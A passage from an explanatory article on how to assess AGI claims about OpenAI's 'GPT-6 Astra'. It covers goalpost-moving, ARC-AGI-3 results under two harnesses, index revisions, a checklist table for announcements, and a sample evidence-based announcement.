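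A critic whose only reason for calling a test too easy is that a machine passed it is evading the result. Readers can check whether the critic would apply the new requirement to people. If AGI must never make a silly mistake, no human being has general intelligence. Readers can also check whether the critic held the same standard before the result. ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not invent that objection when it refused to call Astra AGI in September. LeCun was also consistent, since he had measured AI against cats and dogs for years before he brought them up with Musk.

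ARC Prize may find it harder to stay consistent in its future tests. It is considering how they could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems. A low score on its earlier tests was meaningful because they were hard for machines but manageable for ordinary people. Very few members of the public can improve an AI system, so failing such a test would show that a model was below human level only if the comparison were with AI researchers. The tests could still be very useful, but ARC Prize would need to announce the change in comparison group along with them.

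Those who make the claims can also move the goalposts, by lowering the standard until their current product meets it, and they have more to gain from doing so. Brockman's "most people's AGI threshold" is vaguer than the definition in OpenAI's charter and might be much easier to cross. Huang based his March declaration on a billion-dollar business and his September one on nothing specific.

Revising an index can also change a model's rank, even if no one intends to help or hurt that model. On one version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an independent testing firm, Astra tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed Claude Fable 5.1, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. After the firm revised the index on 7 September, Astra tied with Fable for first place. Index makers have good reasons to replace saturated tests,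 but how big an advance Astra seems to be depends on which version a reader sees.

The simplest protection is to keep the old result on record under its own name. Astra passed ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, and later tests don't change that. A critic who wants to add a requirement can openly propose it as a new milestone, and should state what result would satisfy it before anyone runs the test.

### A checklist for announcements

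Readers have most of what they need to check an announcement if it answers these questions. The last two columns apply the questions to the AGI claims about Astra and to the test result that Brockman cited in support.

| Question | Brockman's and Huang's claims | ARC Prize's result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the definition? | None | Moves needed to finish unfamiliar games |
| Which people are compared? | None | Members of the public; the median of those who finished each level |
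| Which model? | Huang: Astra. Brockman: Astra, or the one before or after | Astra, at six settings of reasoning effort |
| Which harness? | Not stated | Two, both described |
| Who tested it? | The claims come from the developer and its chip supplier | ARC Prize |
| How uncertain is it? | Brockman hedged with "might"; Huang did not | 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with one harness, 17.5 to 62.7 with the other |
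| What would withdraw it? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated, but further private games could contradict it |

The middle column has gaps because neither man connected OpenAI's test results to the word AGI. OpenAI had those results and published them on the day of the briefing.

The uncertainty row matters even when the tester is independent. Live Science reports that a draft OpenAI gave to journalists before the launch listed 98.6 per cent for ARC-AGI-3, while the published page listed 99.9. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's results, the lower one for maximum reasoning effort and the higher one for the setting two steps below, so OpenAI most likely switched to the best of six runs. The 1.3-point gap is smaller than the value of a single game, which is 1.8 points in a set of 55. Picking the best run did little harm here, but on a test where scores vary more, it could produce an apparent milestone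 by chance.

After the launch, OpenAI also changed Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it states falsehoods as fact) from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent, then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attribute such shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with small changes in search of the highest score. They may be right, though a corrected mistake would look the same from outside. A dated list of changes, with the reason for each, would let readers tell the difference.

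Independent tests can also show what an announcement leaves out. Live Science reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra ranked lower than Sol had on workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse on customer support and on reasoning about long documents. Astra's success with unfamiliar games still stands, but these weaker results are directly relevant to a claim about *general* intelligence, and even more relevant to one about economically valuable work.

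An announcement that the evidence could support would be longer than Huang's and would attract less attention:

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that members of the public in San Francisco also played. Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of the levels when it used OpenAI's own memory software and maximum reasoning effort. Its score falls from 98.6 to 62.7 per cent with software that keeps only the model's notes. We will withdraw the claim if Astra needs more moves than such players on most levels of the games that ARC Prize has kept private.
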